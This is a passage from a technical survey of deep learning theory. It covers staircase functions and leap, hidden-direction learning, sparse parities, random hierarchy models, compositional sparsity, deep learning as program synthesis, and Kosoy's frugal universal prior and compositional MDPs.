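Their main example is a sawtooth, made by composing L copies of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. It has 2^(L−1) peaks, yet a network with L layers of two units each can represent it. With unlimited computation, about L⁴ examples are enough to learn any function from a suitable class of such networks, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ganguli and Constantinescu state that NTK regression needs on the order of 4^L examples.

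That figure may be too high. The proof takes a bound for the hardest function of a given kernel norm and applies it to the sawtooth, which need not be the hardest. Only about 2^L waves oscillate no faster than the sawtooth's main wave, so a well-tuned kernel method could probably estimate them all from roughly 2^L examples. The gap would still be exponential. For L = 30, 2^L is about a billion and L⁴ is 810,000.

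The theorem compares amounts of data and doesn't show that training finds the sawtooth. In the experiments, once L reached about 5, no network did better on the sawtooth than a constant guess, whatever the architecture or optimizer. On smooth waves with up to five oscillations, the kernel was competitive with or better than a trained network.

Ganguli and Constantinescu used a sparse parity to show a gap that training does achieve. The function was the product of four unknown inputs out of 30, each +1 or −1. They trained a two-layer network on 10,000 examples with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The network's mean squared error on new inputs was 0.0000003, while the kernel's was 1.01, slightly worse than always guessing zero.

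### Staircases and leaps

Two functions of three unknown inputs show what a network can exploit and a kernel cannot. The inputs are again +1 or −1, and there are 1,000 of them:

- the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
- the single product x₁x₂x₃

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that a two-layer network can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to d, the number of inputs, but cannot learn the product from that few. Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples for either.

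The gradient for a single unit σ(w·x) shows why. Early in training, gradient descent changes the weight wᵢ in proportion to the average of y × xᵢ × σ′(w·x), where y is the label. Each weight starts at about ±1/√d, or 0.03. If y is x₁x₂x₃, the two factors of x₁ in the formula for w₁ cancel, which leaves the average of x₂x₃σ′(w·x). This is about w₂w₃, or 0.001, up to a constant that depends on σ. A single example contributes noise of order 1, so it takes about a million examples to detect such a small average.

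In the staircase, each term makes the next one easier to detect.

| Weight | Term that moves it | Size of the average at the start | Size once the earlier weights are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | x₁ | about 1 | about 1 |
| w₂ | x₁x₂ | w₁, about 0.03 | about 1 |
| w₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | w₁w₂, about 0.001 | about 1 |

The first term makes the weight w₁ grow quickly. Once w₁ is large, the second term has a clear effect on w₂, and then the third has a clear effect on w₃.

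Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalized this with a quantity called the leap. When a function is written as a sum of products, ordered so that each adds as few new inputs as possible, its leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds. The staircase has leap 1 and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ also has leap 1, because the last product adds no new inputs.

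Their conjecture concerns online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a fresh example at every step. For almost all functions of a fixed number of inputs, they conjecture that a fully connected network reaches a small error if and only if the number of steps is at least about

d^max(Leap − 1, 1),

ignoring logarithms. Each step takes about d operations in a network of fixed size, so the total running time is about d^max(Leap, 2). For d = 1,000, leaving out constants, this gives:

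| Target | Leap | Steps, and examples | Running time | Examples for a kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 billion |

In one experiment with 100 inputs, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers of a network together on a sum of four products. The products had 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, and each included all the inputs of the one before. The error stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, once for each product. The flat periods were consistent with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

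The proofs establish only part of the conjecture. The 2022 theorem concerns two-layer networks, and its proof that learning succeeds assumes the layers are trained one at a time. It also excludes a negligible set of staircase-like functions, some of them highly symmetric, on which training fails. The 2023 theorem covers only certain sums of nested products. It assumes Gaussian inputs and a procedure that trains the layers separately and resets weights that grow too large. The general conjecture about ordinary training rests on experiments and on a matching lower bound for algorithms that have access only to noisy averages of y × φ(x).

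According to *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025), kernel regression can learn staircase functions, as neural networks can, if one repeatedly uses the fitted function's derivatives to reweight the data and then fits again. The important property is that the features change in response to the data.

### Finding a hidden direction

With Gaussian inputs, the simplest comparable target is a single-index model, y = g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector and g is a function of one variable. A multi-index model has several such vectors. About d examples contain enough information to find u, but an efficient algorithm may need many more.

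Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that online SGD needs about d^max(p − 1, 1) examples, where p is what they call the information exponent of g. This is the lowest nonzero degree in the expansion of g(z), with z = u·x, in Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. Except in the simplest cases, SGD uses almost all of these examples to get a rough estimate of u, after which the error falls quickly. The theorem covers unmodified online SGD, but the model already has the right g and only has to learn the direction u.

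The function g(z) = z³ has exponent 1 because z³ and z are correlated. The function g(z) = z³ − 3z has exponent 3, so its labels have no correlation with z or z². It is still easy to find u by discarding every example with a label of 2 or less and averaging the remaining inputs. The label exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so this average points along u.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, used this idea to define a second measure, the generative exponent k, which is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. They proved that statistical query algorithms need about d^(k/2) examples when k is above 2, and gave an efficient algorithm that succeeds with about d^max(k/2, 1). Their algorithm works with matrices and does not train a network. Here are the two exponents for some choices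 of g, with the number of examples for d = 1,000, again without constants.

| g(z) | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Online SGD | Damian and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 1 billion | 1 million |

The generative exponent of a polynomial is at most 2, but Damian and colleagues constructed smooth functions with arbitrarily large generative exponents. Lattice methods, which are not statistical query algorithms, can beat the lower bound for some periodic functions if the labels have no noise.

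### Why reusing data changes the answer

Online SGD can't transform the labels, but SGD that uses the same example twice can. As the previous section noted, one step on an example (x, y) turns zero weights into a multiple of y × x. On a second step with the same example, the input w·x to a unit σ(w·x) is therefore a multiple of y × ‖x‖², and the gradient contains

y × σ′(c × y) × x,

where c is roughly the same for every example. If σ′ has a quadratic term, this includes y³ × x. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, the average of y × z is zero, but the average of y³ × z is 324, so the second step moves the weights towards u. With a fresh example in the second step, w·x would depend on an unrelated label and the effect would disappear.

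*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) first used this effect to show that two steps on the same large batch can partly recover directions that online SGD takes much longer to find. Lee and colleagues then proved that a two-layer network can learn any single-index polynomial to small error from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that training on a fixed dataset would need about d^(p/2) examples.

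The theorem covers a modified procedure that trains the layers one at a time, reuses batches on a special schedule and gives different units different activation functions. But in an experiment with a standard ReLU network and g(z) = z³ − 3z (up to scaling), plain gradient descent on one fixed dataset reached a low error with roughly d examples, while online SGD didn't find even a rough direction after on the order of d² examples.

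It remains unclear exactly when ordinary training gains this advantage. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that the learning rate can also determine which of the two exponents governs SGD. It also notes that the best known bounds for gradient descent with tiny steps on the full dataset still depend on the information exponent, which is puzzling because this method reuses every example at every step.

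The strongest result for functions with several hidden directions is in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that a two-layer network can learn most multi-index polynomials from about d examples in about d² time, which is close to the best possible. Early in training, each step strengthens the hidden directions relative to the noise. If this continues for too long, all the units line up with the strongest direction and the network misses the others, so training of the first layer has to stop at an intermediate point.

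This theorem also concerns layer-by-layer training, and it excludes targets with directions that can be found only after others, even when the labels are transformed. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with a concurrent result on standard gradient descent, which shows only that the network partly recovers some of the directions. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that with very noisy labels, efficient algorithms can need far more data than the information-theoretic minimum, even for targets that otherwise look easy.

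### Sparse parities in practice

Transforming the labels doesn't help with a parity. The label is always +1 or −1, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label. A sparse parity, which depends on only k of n inputs, is therefore a good test of what gradient descent can do without a staircase. Ordinary training can't learn full parities, as the previous section explained.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 inputs out of n = 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 main configurations of architecture and width, three kinds of random starting weights, three loss functions and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which SGD reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The networks started with no preference for sparse functions,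 and there are 27,405 ways to choose 4 inputs out of 30. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k.

The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. If training had been searching at random during this plateau, some trials would have succeeded almost at once, but none of a million did. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant inputs grew steadily while the error stayed flat. The scaling got worse for larger n, so these experiments don't show that the same rate continues. The experiments cover ordinary training, whereas the accompanying theorem for two-layer networks uses batches whose size grows as a power of n, with an exponent that increases with k, and allows each layer its own learning-rate schedule.

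A larger network can partly make up for limited data. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound for training with noisy gradients: the number of weights times the number of steps times the number of examples, divided by the probability of success, must be at least on the order of the number of possible sets of k inputs. In the paper's experiments, with 50 runs for each setting, wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. A wider network has more units, so it is more likely that some start with weights that happen to favour the right inputs. Wider networks with mostly zero starting weights also did better on 16 real tabular classification tasks.

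### Deeper networks and hierarchical targets

Two-layer networks can learn new features only once, in the first layer. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) studies a target function that is easier to learn with two stages of feature learning. The target combines d Gaussian inputs into about √d hidden directions, combines those into nonlinear features, and then applies another function to the features. A kernel method with d^κ examples can fit only a polynomial approximation of degree κ. A two-layer network can find the hidden directions from about d^1.5 examples, or 32,000 when d is 1,000, but then it acts like a kernel method on those directions. With the same amount of data, a three-layer network can learn the nonlinear features in its second layer, and then the whole function. The argument treats the layers one at a time, so it doesn't establish what happens when they all train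 together.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) has the strongest result on depth. In its setting, each training example has many yes-or-no labels, arranged in levels. Labels at the first level are simple functions of the input, and labels at each later level are simple functions of those at the level before. A function is "simple" here if it is the sign of a polynomial of some fixed degree K. An image might have first-level labels for curves and dark regions, second-level labels for wheels and windows, and a third-level label for cars. The learning algorithm is given all the labels but not their levels.

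Daniely proved that a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to the output of the block before, can learn such a hierarchy in polynomial time. The procedure trains one block at a time:

1. Give the block random inner weights and never change them.
2. Train only its outer weights, which start at zero, to improve the predictions of all the labels.
3. Freeze the block and move on to the next one.

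The first block learns the first-level labels. Later blocks improve these predictions until the second-level labels become simple functions of the network's output, and so on up the hierarchy. Because the inner weights are fixed, each stage is a convex problem, like kernel regression. The intermediate labels help the network learn the higher levels, as the lower terms do in a staircase function.

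Earlier results of this kind covered only functions that a circuit of logarithmic depth can compute. Daniely's hierarchy can contain any circuit of polynomial size, including a cipher that would be intractable to learn from its final output alone. But the bound on the amount of data grows as the number of labels to the power 2K + 1, which is 10^21 for 1,000 labels and K = 3.

### How close this comes to a frugal universal prior

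*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) mentions staircase functions as a proposed model of what deep networks learn efficiently. They have several shortcomings as a model of the hypotheses in a frugal universal prior.

These running times grow exponentially with the length of a hypothesis's description, as in a search through all short programs. Specifying k of d inputs takes about k log₂ d bits, and the conjectured running time for learning a single product of k inputs is d^k, which is 2 raised to that number of bits. For example, specifying 10 of 1,000 inputs takes about 100 bits, and finding them takes about 10^30 steps. The usual statement that such functions can be learned in polynomial time treats k as a constant.

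A function with a short description can still have a large leap. The product x₁x₂x₃ is shorter to write than the staircase that contains it, but according to the conjecture it takes about 1,000 times as long to learn when there are 1,000 inputs. A prior that favoured short descriptions would put more weight on the harder function. To guarantee efficient learning, the prior would also have to exclude functions with large leaps or give them very little weight.

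Even a leap of 1 doesn't guarantee that a network can learn a function that depends on many inputs. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a long parity added to a weighted sum of the same inputs. This function has a leap of 1, and the network can identify the relevant inputs from the sum, but it may still be unable to fit the parity. Similarly, *Position* (2025) points out that compositional sparsity allows a network to represent a function efficiently but doesn't ensure that the network can learn it.

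All these theorems also concern prediction. None gives a way to plan or a bound on regret, and the earlier results on exploration show that efficient prediction isn't enough for either. Most of the theorems assume independent random coordinates, whereas an agent's observations depend on one another and on its past actions.

Daniely's class is by far the richest, and its theorem allows any distribution of inputs, as long as the examples are independent. Daniely argues that people supply the necessary labels, and that the internet contains so many, from very simple to very complex, that they probably form a hierarchy. This might help explain the success of language models. But the theorem requires every example to have all its labels, while real examples usually have only one or a few. An agent that learns from its own observations and rewards has no teacher to provide the rest.

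## Compositional structure as an explanation of deep learning

Networks learn staircase functions and Daniely's hierarchies by picking up simple parts first and building on them. Tomaso Poggio of MIT and several colleagues think that a structure of this kind, compositional sparsity, explains why deep learning works. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of functions that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of these functions is polynomial in d. According to *Position*, every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property, so a deep network can represent any such function without an exponential number of parameters.

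### From program to circuit to network

The proof converts a program into a network. *Position* gives the first two steps, and *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) adds the third.

1. Turn the program into a circuit of logic gates. Each step of a Turing machine depends only on its internal state and the small part of its memory that it is reading, so simple gates can reproduce it. A run of T steps becomes a circuit of about T log T gates.
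2. Break up the large gates. An AND of 12 inputs, for example, becomes a tree of 11 ANDs with two inputs each.
3. Replace every gate with a few ReLU units. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND, and ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1) computes XOR.

Ignoring constant factors, a program that takes 1,000 steps becomes a circuit of about 10,000 gates and a network of similar size. If the function takes real numbers, one first rounds them to a fixed number of bits.

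A function of 16 variables with this structure, such as a binary tree of two-variable functions, can take far fewer numbers to describe than a generic one. In the tree, eight functions each combine two of the inputs, four combine those results in pairs, and so on up to a single output, for a total of 15 functions. Describing a generic function of k variables to within an error of ε takes roughly (1/ε)^k numbers, which are its values on a grid with 1/ε points in each direction.

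| Function of 16 variables | Parameters for ε = 0.1 | Parameters for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 10^16 | 10^32 |
| Binary tree, in a deep network that mirrors it | 1,500 | 150,000 |

Smoothness reduces both counts. If the functions have two bounded derivatives, the exponents halve, and the first column becomes 10^8 and 150. The count for the tree assumes that errors stay small as they pass upward. Poggio shows that if each part can magnify an error by a factor of K, the error after L levels can be L × K^(L−1) times that of a single part. With K = 2, this factor is 32 for the four levels of this tree, but about 6 × 10^31 for 100 levels. Circuits avoid this problem because the ReLU gates are exact.

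A network with one hidden layer may need as many parameters for the hardest trees as for a generic function. The sum of 16 inputs is also a binary tree, but a single linear unit can compute it. Poggio's example of a function that requires depth is the product of eight variables. If the inputs can only be +1 or −1, however, this product is a parity, and one hidden layer of about eight units can compute it.

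### Representing a function without being able to learn it

A pseudorandom function with a fixed key can be computed quickly, so it is compositionally sparse and a deep network of modest size can represent it. But no efficient learner can predict it from examples. *Position* acknowledges this gap between representing a function and learning it. Compositional sparsity also doesn't distinguish good networks from bad ones, since a network with random weights computes a compositionally sparse function, and so does one that has merely memorized its training data.

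*A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) nevertheless argues that the property makes optimization tractable because the number of parameters is no longer exponential. This doesn't follow. A circuit with 16 inputs and 100 two-input gates has few parts, but there are at least 10^328 ways to choose and connect the gates. The networks that compute ciphers also have polynomially many parameters. Poggio adds that gradient descent often finds a sparse structure only when the network is dense and has far more parameters than the final function needs.

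The same paper predicts that one can remove most of the weights in a transformer's feed-forward layers with little loss of accuracy. Poggio cites emerging evidence that up to 99% of a language model's weights are sometimes unnecessary. This would support the idea that trained networks are compositionally sparse, but the theorem doesn't imply that they are, because a function can have a sparse representation that training doesn't find.

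*Position* gives a more modest reply, pointing to subclasses that are learnable, such as staircase functions, and to architectures that build in some of the structure. In a convolutional network, for example, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. The paper leaves open which patterns of composition a learner can discover from data, and whether gradient descent can discover them without further help.

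Both papers also rely on a theorem that any function computable in polynomial time is efficiently learnable if the training data include the value of every part, because the learner can then learn each part separately. For example, if a gate combines two of 100 values that the learner can see, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 16 possible two-input gates, which makes 79,200 candidates. About 1,600 random examples are enough to find, with 99% confidence, a candidate that is right at least 99% of the time. The theorem applies even to a cipher, because the full set of intermediate values reveals the key. It doesn't explain how a network could learn a composition from inputs and final labels alone.

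### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied this question with an artificial task called the random hierarchy model. It imitates the way a picture of a person contains a face, which in turn contains eyes and a mouth. Each example comes from the following process:

1. Pick a class label at random.
2. Replace the label with a string of s high-level features, chosen at random from m strings that all stand for that class.
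3. Replace each feature with a string of s lower-level features, chosen from m strings that stand for that feature. Repeat until there have been L rounds of replacement in all.

The learner sees the final string, which has s^L features, and the label. Strings that stand for the same thing are called synonyms. The experimenter draws the lists of synonyms at random when setting up the task and then keeps them fixed. No string stands for two things, so the final string determines the label.

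Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and measured how many examples they needed to reduce the error to a tenth of that of random guessing. With n_c classes, the number was close to n_c × m^L. This grows only as a power of the input length, although the number of possible examples grows exponentially. For eight classes, eight features at each level, eight synonyms and strings of length two, the formula gives:

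| Rounds of replacement (L) | Input length | Examples a deep network needs | Possible examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10^14 |

Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. Two-layer networks learned the task only from a sizeable fraction of all possible examples. Cagnetta and colleagues tested them only with L = 2, so the claim that a shallow network would need about 10^14 examples when L = 4 is an extrapolation. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples when their weights stayed close to their initial values, which made them behave like fixed kernels.

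Deep networks succeed because synonyms for a feature have the same statistical relationship with the label. A network that detects this can treat the synonyms as one symbol, which shortens the string by a factor of s, and then do the same at the next level. To check that networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each hidden layer changed. From the second layer on, the networks became insensitive to these swaps at about the same training-set size at which they learned the task. The correlation between short strings and the label also becomes large enough to detect at this size.

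The model doesn't require the usual assumptions that make high-dimensional learning feasible. Changing one feature can change the label, the label depends on every part of the input, and for some settings every possible string occurs. But learning does require correlations between neighbouring inputs and the label, which come from drawing the synonyms at random. With two classes, two features and two synonyms, one possible draw makes 00 and 11 stand for one feature and 01 and 10 for the other. If this happens at every level, the label is the parity of the whole string. For 32 inputs, the formula predicts that 64 examples are enough, but no pair of neighbouring inputs is correlated with the label, and ordinary gradient descent fails. The formula describes typical tasks with many synonyms, where such balanced rules are rare.

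*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) extends the model to sparse data and studies how networks become insensitive to irrelevant changes in the input. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), Ren, Dandi and colleagues turned the main experimental finding into a theorem by proving that gradient descent can train an L-layer convolutional network on the task with about m^L examples and polynomially many steps. Unlike Daniely's theorem, theirs needs no labels for the intermediate levels.

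Their procedure trains one layer at a time, and each layer consists of fixed random features with trainable weights on top. Ren and colleagues give three conditions that together make this kind of training work:

- The label correlates with the lowest-level parts, so the first layer can learn something before the others have learned anything.
- When a layer fits this correlation, it doesn't also absorb patterns that belong to higher levels, because later layers could not correct the mistake.
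- A layer that fits the correlation also produces features that the next layer can use.

In the random hierarchy model, the first layer gives synonyms nearly the same output, so the next layer can use that output in place of the hidden feature. The theorem assumes that the designer knows s and can match the network to the tree. The claim that shallow networks fail remains a conjecture.

### Intermediate steps and easier examples

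Parities violate the first of these conditions, but a teacher can make up for the missing correlation by showing intermediate results. Suppose the label is the parity of the bits at an unknown set of positions in a 30-bit string, and the teacher also shows the running parity after each position. The learner then only has to work out whether a 1 in each position changes the running parity, so it answers 30 easy yes-or-no questions instead of choosing among about a billion sets. The theorem that transformers can learn parities with a chain of thought (a written series of intermediate steps) uses the same kind of help.

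Easier examples can also help, even without intermediate steps. A string with a single 1 has odd parity exactly when that position is in S, so 30 such strings identify the whole set. A curriculum could start with these strings and then move to random ones. The final task is unchanged, but the early examples contain the correlations that random strings lack.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of this help a learner needs. A machine starts in some state, reads one symbol at a time, and updates its state by the same unknown rule at each step. The learner must predict the state after T steps. It can request the state at any point it chooses, and each request counts as one label. Learning from final states alone is computationally intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Requesting every state makes the computation manageable,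 but the number of labels is then at least proportional to T.

Learning to predict short stretches and chaining the predictions together does not by itself save many labels, because errors accumulate. A chain of L predictions is guaranteed to be right 75% of the time only if each prediction is wrong at most 1/(4L) of the time. For single steps and T = 1,000,000, that is one error in four million, and reaching this accuracy directly takes about as many labels as before.

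Rajaraman and colleagues therefore combine chaining with boosting, a method that trains several mediocre predictors, each mainly on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote. With stretches of τ steps, the number of labels is roughly proportional to τ + T/τ. This is smallest when τ = √T, which reduces a million labels to about 2,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm then repeatedly divides the stretches into shorter ones, until the number of labels grows more slowly than any power of T.

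A second algorithm improves a model that can already solve short problems. Suppose the model gets a ten-step stretch right half the time. Its chance of getting all 100 stretches of a 1,000-step problem right is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), so if it were rewarded only for correct final answers, it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. The algorithm instead uses the model's successes on short stretches to train it on longer ones. The resources this takes depend on how often the model solves a ten-step stretch, rather than on its chance of solving the whole problem.

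This requires a verifier that can check a guess about the state at any point, but many real problems only allow the final answer to be checked. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge two other simplifications. Their machines are deterministic, and each new state depends only on the previous state and the current symbol, while a transformer can use its whole history. Their algorithms also call an oracle that finds a rule consistent with the observed single steps. If one step were itself a cipher, that oracle would have no efficient implementation.

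Intermediate targets seem to matter for ordinary networks too. A commenter on Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) recalled an experiment in which a network had to compute the XOR of several simple image classifications. Training on the final answer alone stopped working at about four images, but training with a target for each image worked for up to 20.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

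Furman makes a stronger claim than Poggio, arguing that deep learning works because training is a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data, and so resembles a version of Solomonoff induction that can be run in practice. Furman uses "program" to mean a composition of simple pieces with few inputs each, which is close to Poggio's definition. Furman doesn't claim to have originated the idea and describes it as common among researchers at leading AI companies.

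The most direct evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers who examined the weights found that the network had placed the numbers on circles and was adding them with trigonometric identities. To add a and b, it checks each possible answer c by computing

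cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several values of k. All the cosines equal 1 only when c is the right answer.

Furman's other main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Its dog head detector takes input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network also reuses simple parts, such as edge detectors, across many categories.

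The rest of the evidence is indirect. The same network can generalize well when trained on real labels and memorize random ones. A search biased toward simple programs would behave this way, because only the real labels have a simple explanation. Networks with different architectures also tend to develop similar internal representations, as they might if they were finding similar programs.

Furman admits that clear examples like the modular adder are rare, and blames this partly on the tools researchers use to look inside networks. A neuroscientist who recorded from the transistors of a games console would also struggle to find the program it was running. The limits of these tools may explain the shortage of evidence, but they don't make up for it. In the adder, a penalty on large weights drove the network towards the simpler solution, and nobody knows how far that explanation extends to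 other networks.

Another difficulty is theoretical. Programs are discrete but weights are continuous, so a network that runs one program can be changed smoothly into a network that runs another, with no obvious point where the first program stops and the second begins. Furman hopes that singular learning theory, which studies models with redundant parameters, will supply a suitable definition. For example, a network with units that never fire is effectively a smaller network.

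The other difficulty is explaining how gradient descent could find simple programs in reasonable time, when every known approximation to Solomonoff induction takes exponential time or worse. Gradient descent uses only the loss near its current weights, and the loss doesn't measure how simple a program is. Furman speculates that simple programs lie on the path to more complex ones that share their parts. This is true of staircase functions, but it isn't guaranteed for most short programs.

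In the replies to the post, Furman agreed with one commenter that Bayesian learning and gradient descent differ substantially. A Bayesian learner with unlimited computation would find a pseudorandom function in a large enough network, but gradient descent will almost never find one. Deep learning therefore can't be a search over all short programs, and the hypothesis needs an account of which programs training can reach.

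Another commenter, Artemy, pointed out that a network is already a program, and that all networks with a given architecture have the same length. On this view, the claim should be that training finds simple functions. Furman replied that gradient descent works only with a particular implementation of a function, and that two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. Artemy also noted that architecture and training on altered copies of the data both affect how well networks generalize, which suggests that a universal preference for simplicity is not the whole explanation.

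A commenter with a doctorate in program synthesis objected that Furman used the term in an unusual way, then wondered who would disagree with the underlying claim. Furman answered that many machine-learning researchers still see networks as black boxes that fit curves.

*deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction 1* includes a similar proposal in a dialogue with Lucius. One of its footnotes describes a problem with any close comparison to Solomonoff induction. Networks resemble circuits, and a short program that runs for a long time can require a huge circuit, so a preference for small circuits is different from a preference for short programs.

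### Kosoy's conjecture

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists deep learning theory as one way to find the frugal universal prior, since Kosoy suspects deep learning already learns it. That suspicion is easier to defend than the comparison of deep learning with Solomonoff induction, because a frugal prior can exclude pseudorandom functions or give them very little weight.

The random hierarchy model offers some support. For the task with 16 inputs described above, specifying the rules takes about 700 bits, so a search through all possible rules would take up to 2^700 steps, but a deep network needs only about 33,000 examples. For sparse parities, by contrast, learning time grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to specify them. Some classes of hypotheses with long descriptions are therefore learnable in practice, provided that the low-level parts correlate with the label. However,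 the random hierarchy model involves prediction but not planning.

Kosoy gives this theory a low priority because academics already study it and a breakthrough could make AI more capable. Kosoy still considers it a reasonable choice for alignment researchers who are especially well placed to contribute and have the judgement to withhold dangerous results. University and company researchers proved the theorems about hierarchies and curricula, which supports the first reason. The theorems also illustrate the concern about capabilities, because a method that extends a model's competence from ten-step problems to 1,000-step problems would help anyone trying to build a more powerful AI.

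## Languages that build large models from small parts

CORAL is designing compositional languages to find the frugal universal prior. A world of n objects with k possible states each has k^n joint states, which is too many to handle one at a time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concludes that any realistic algorithm must exploit structure, such as parts that are far apart in space or processes that run on different scales of space or time.

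### Short descriptions of hard worlds

Planning can be hard even when the environment has a short description. Suppose an agent faces a row of dials and a few buttons. Each button moves every dial at once, and a small table for each dial lists where each button sends it from each position. The agent gets a reward when all the dials show their marked positions. It can see everything, and the dials don't affect one another. With ten dials that have 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 positions, the tables cover only 129 positions, but there are about 6.5 billion joint states. If there is only one button and it moves every dial forward by one, the agent may need billions of presses to line them all up.

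Each dial is a finite automaton that reads the agent's button presses, and the agent needs a sequence that every automaton accepts. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete. The problem is NP-hard even if the agent has only a polynomial number of presses, because each dial can check one clause of a 3-SAT formula whose variables the agent sets with its presses.

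The dial world is a factored MDP, which describes the state by a list of variables and gives a compact rule for how each one changes. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that planning in factored MDPs with random events is PSPACE-complete for polynomially many steps and EXPTIME-complete without that limit. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve in exponential time, and they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. More flexible descriptions, such as a logic circuit that computes the next state, are at least as hard to plan with.

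### Separate parts and separate time scales

Kosoy's compositional polytope-MDPs avoid these difficulties by allowing only two ways to combine models: a union of parts that don't interact and don't move in step, and a hierarchy of time scales. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the optimal policy can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description. The paper only outlines the operations and doesn't include a proof.

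The dial example shows why separation helps. If each dial had its own buttons and its own reward, the agent could plan for each dial separately and would have to consider 129 positions in total instead of 6.5 billion joint states.

Parts that don't affect one another may still compete for the agent's time. Suppose the agent can work on only one part per round, and rewards shrink by a constant factor with each round of delay. Planning is easy if the other parts don't change in the meantime. John Gittins showed in the 1970s how to compute a score for each part from that part alone, and the best policy is to work on the part with the highest score. But if the other parts keep changing, planning is PSPACE-hard, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved. A useful union operation therefore has to restrict how the parts share the agent's time as well as how they affect one another.

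For example, in a time hierarchy for a courier, the slow model describes the route across town, and the fast model describes the courier's steps inside one building. Suppose the slow model gives the rest of the route a value of 10 if the courier leaves by the north door and 4 if the courier leaves by the south door. Each step subtracts 1, and the north door is five steps away and the south door one. The courier should go north, for a net value of 5 instead of 3. If roadworks reduce the north door's value to 7, its net value falls to 2, and the courier should go south.

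The courier earns nothing for standing at a door, so the doors have only instrumental value, meaning they are worth reaching for what they lead to. Kosoy thinks the hierarchy is a natural way to formalize instrumental value. It also lets a planner ignore the individual steps inside the building. If every policy eventually leaves the building, the exit probabilities the courier can achieve form a polytope, because randomizing between two policies gives a mixture of their probabilities. The planner can then use this polytope as the slow model's set of available actions.

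According to Kosoy, the language still needs an account of how states and actions appear to the agent, more operations, and an infra-Bayesian version. It also needs regret bounds, first for learners with unlimited computation and then for efficient ones.

### Automata joined by wires

String machines are a more expressive candidate. Kosoy devised them partly to describe beliefs about computer programs, which have a branching structure that an ordinary automaton can't read directly. A string machine is a diagram of boxes joined by wires, which mathematicians call a string diagram. Each box contains a transducer, an automaton that produces output as well as changing state.

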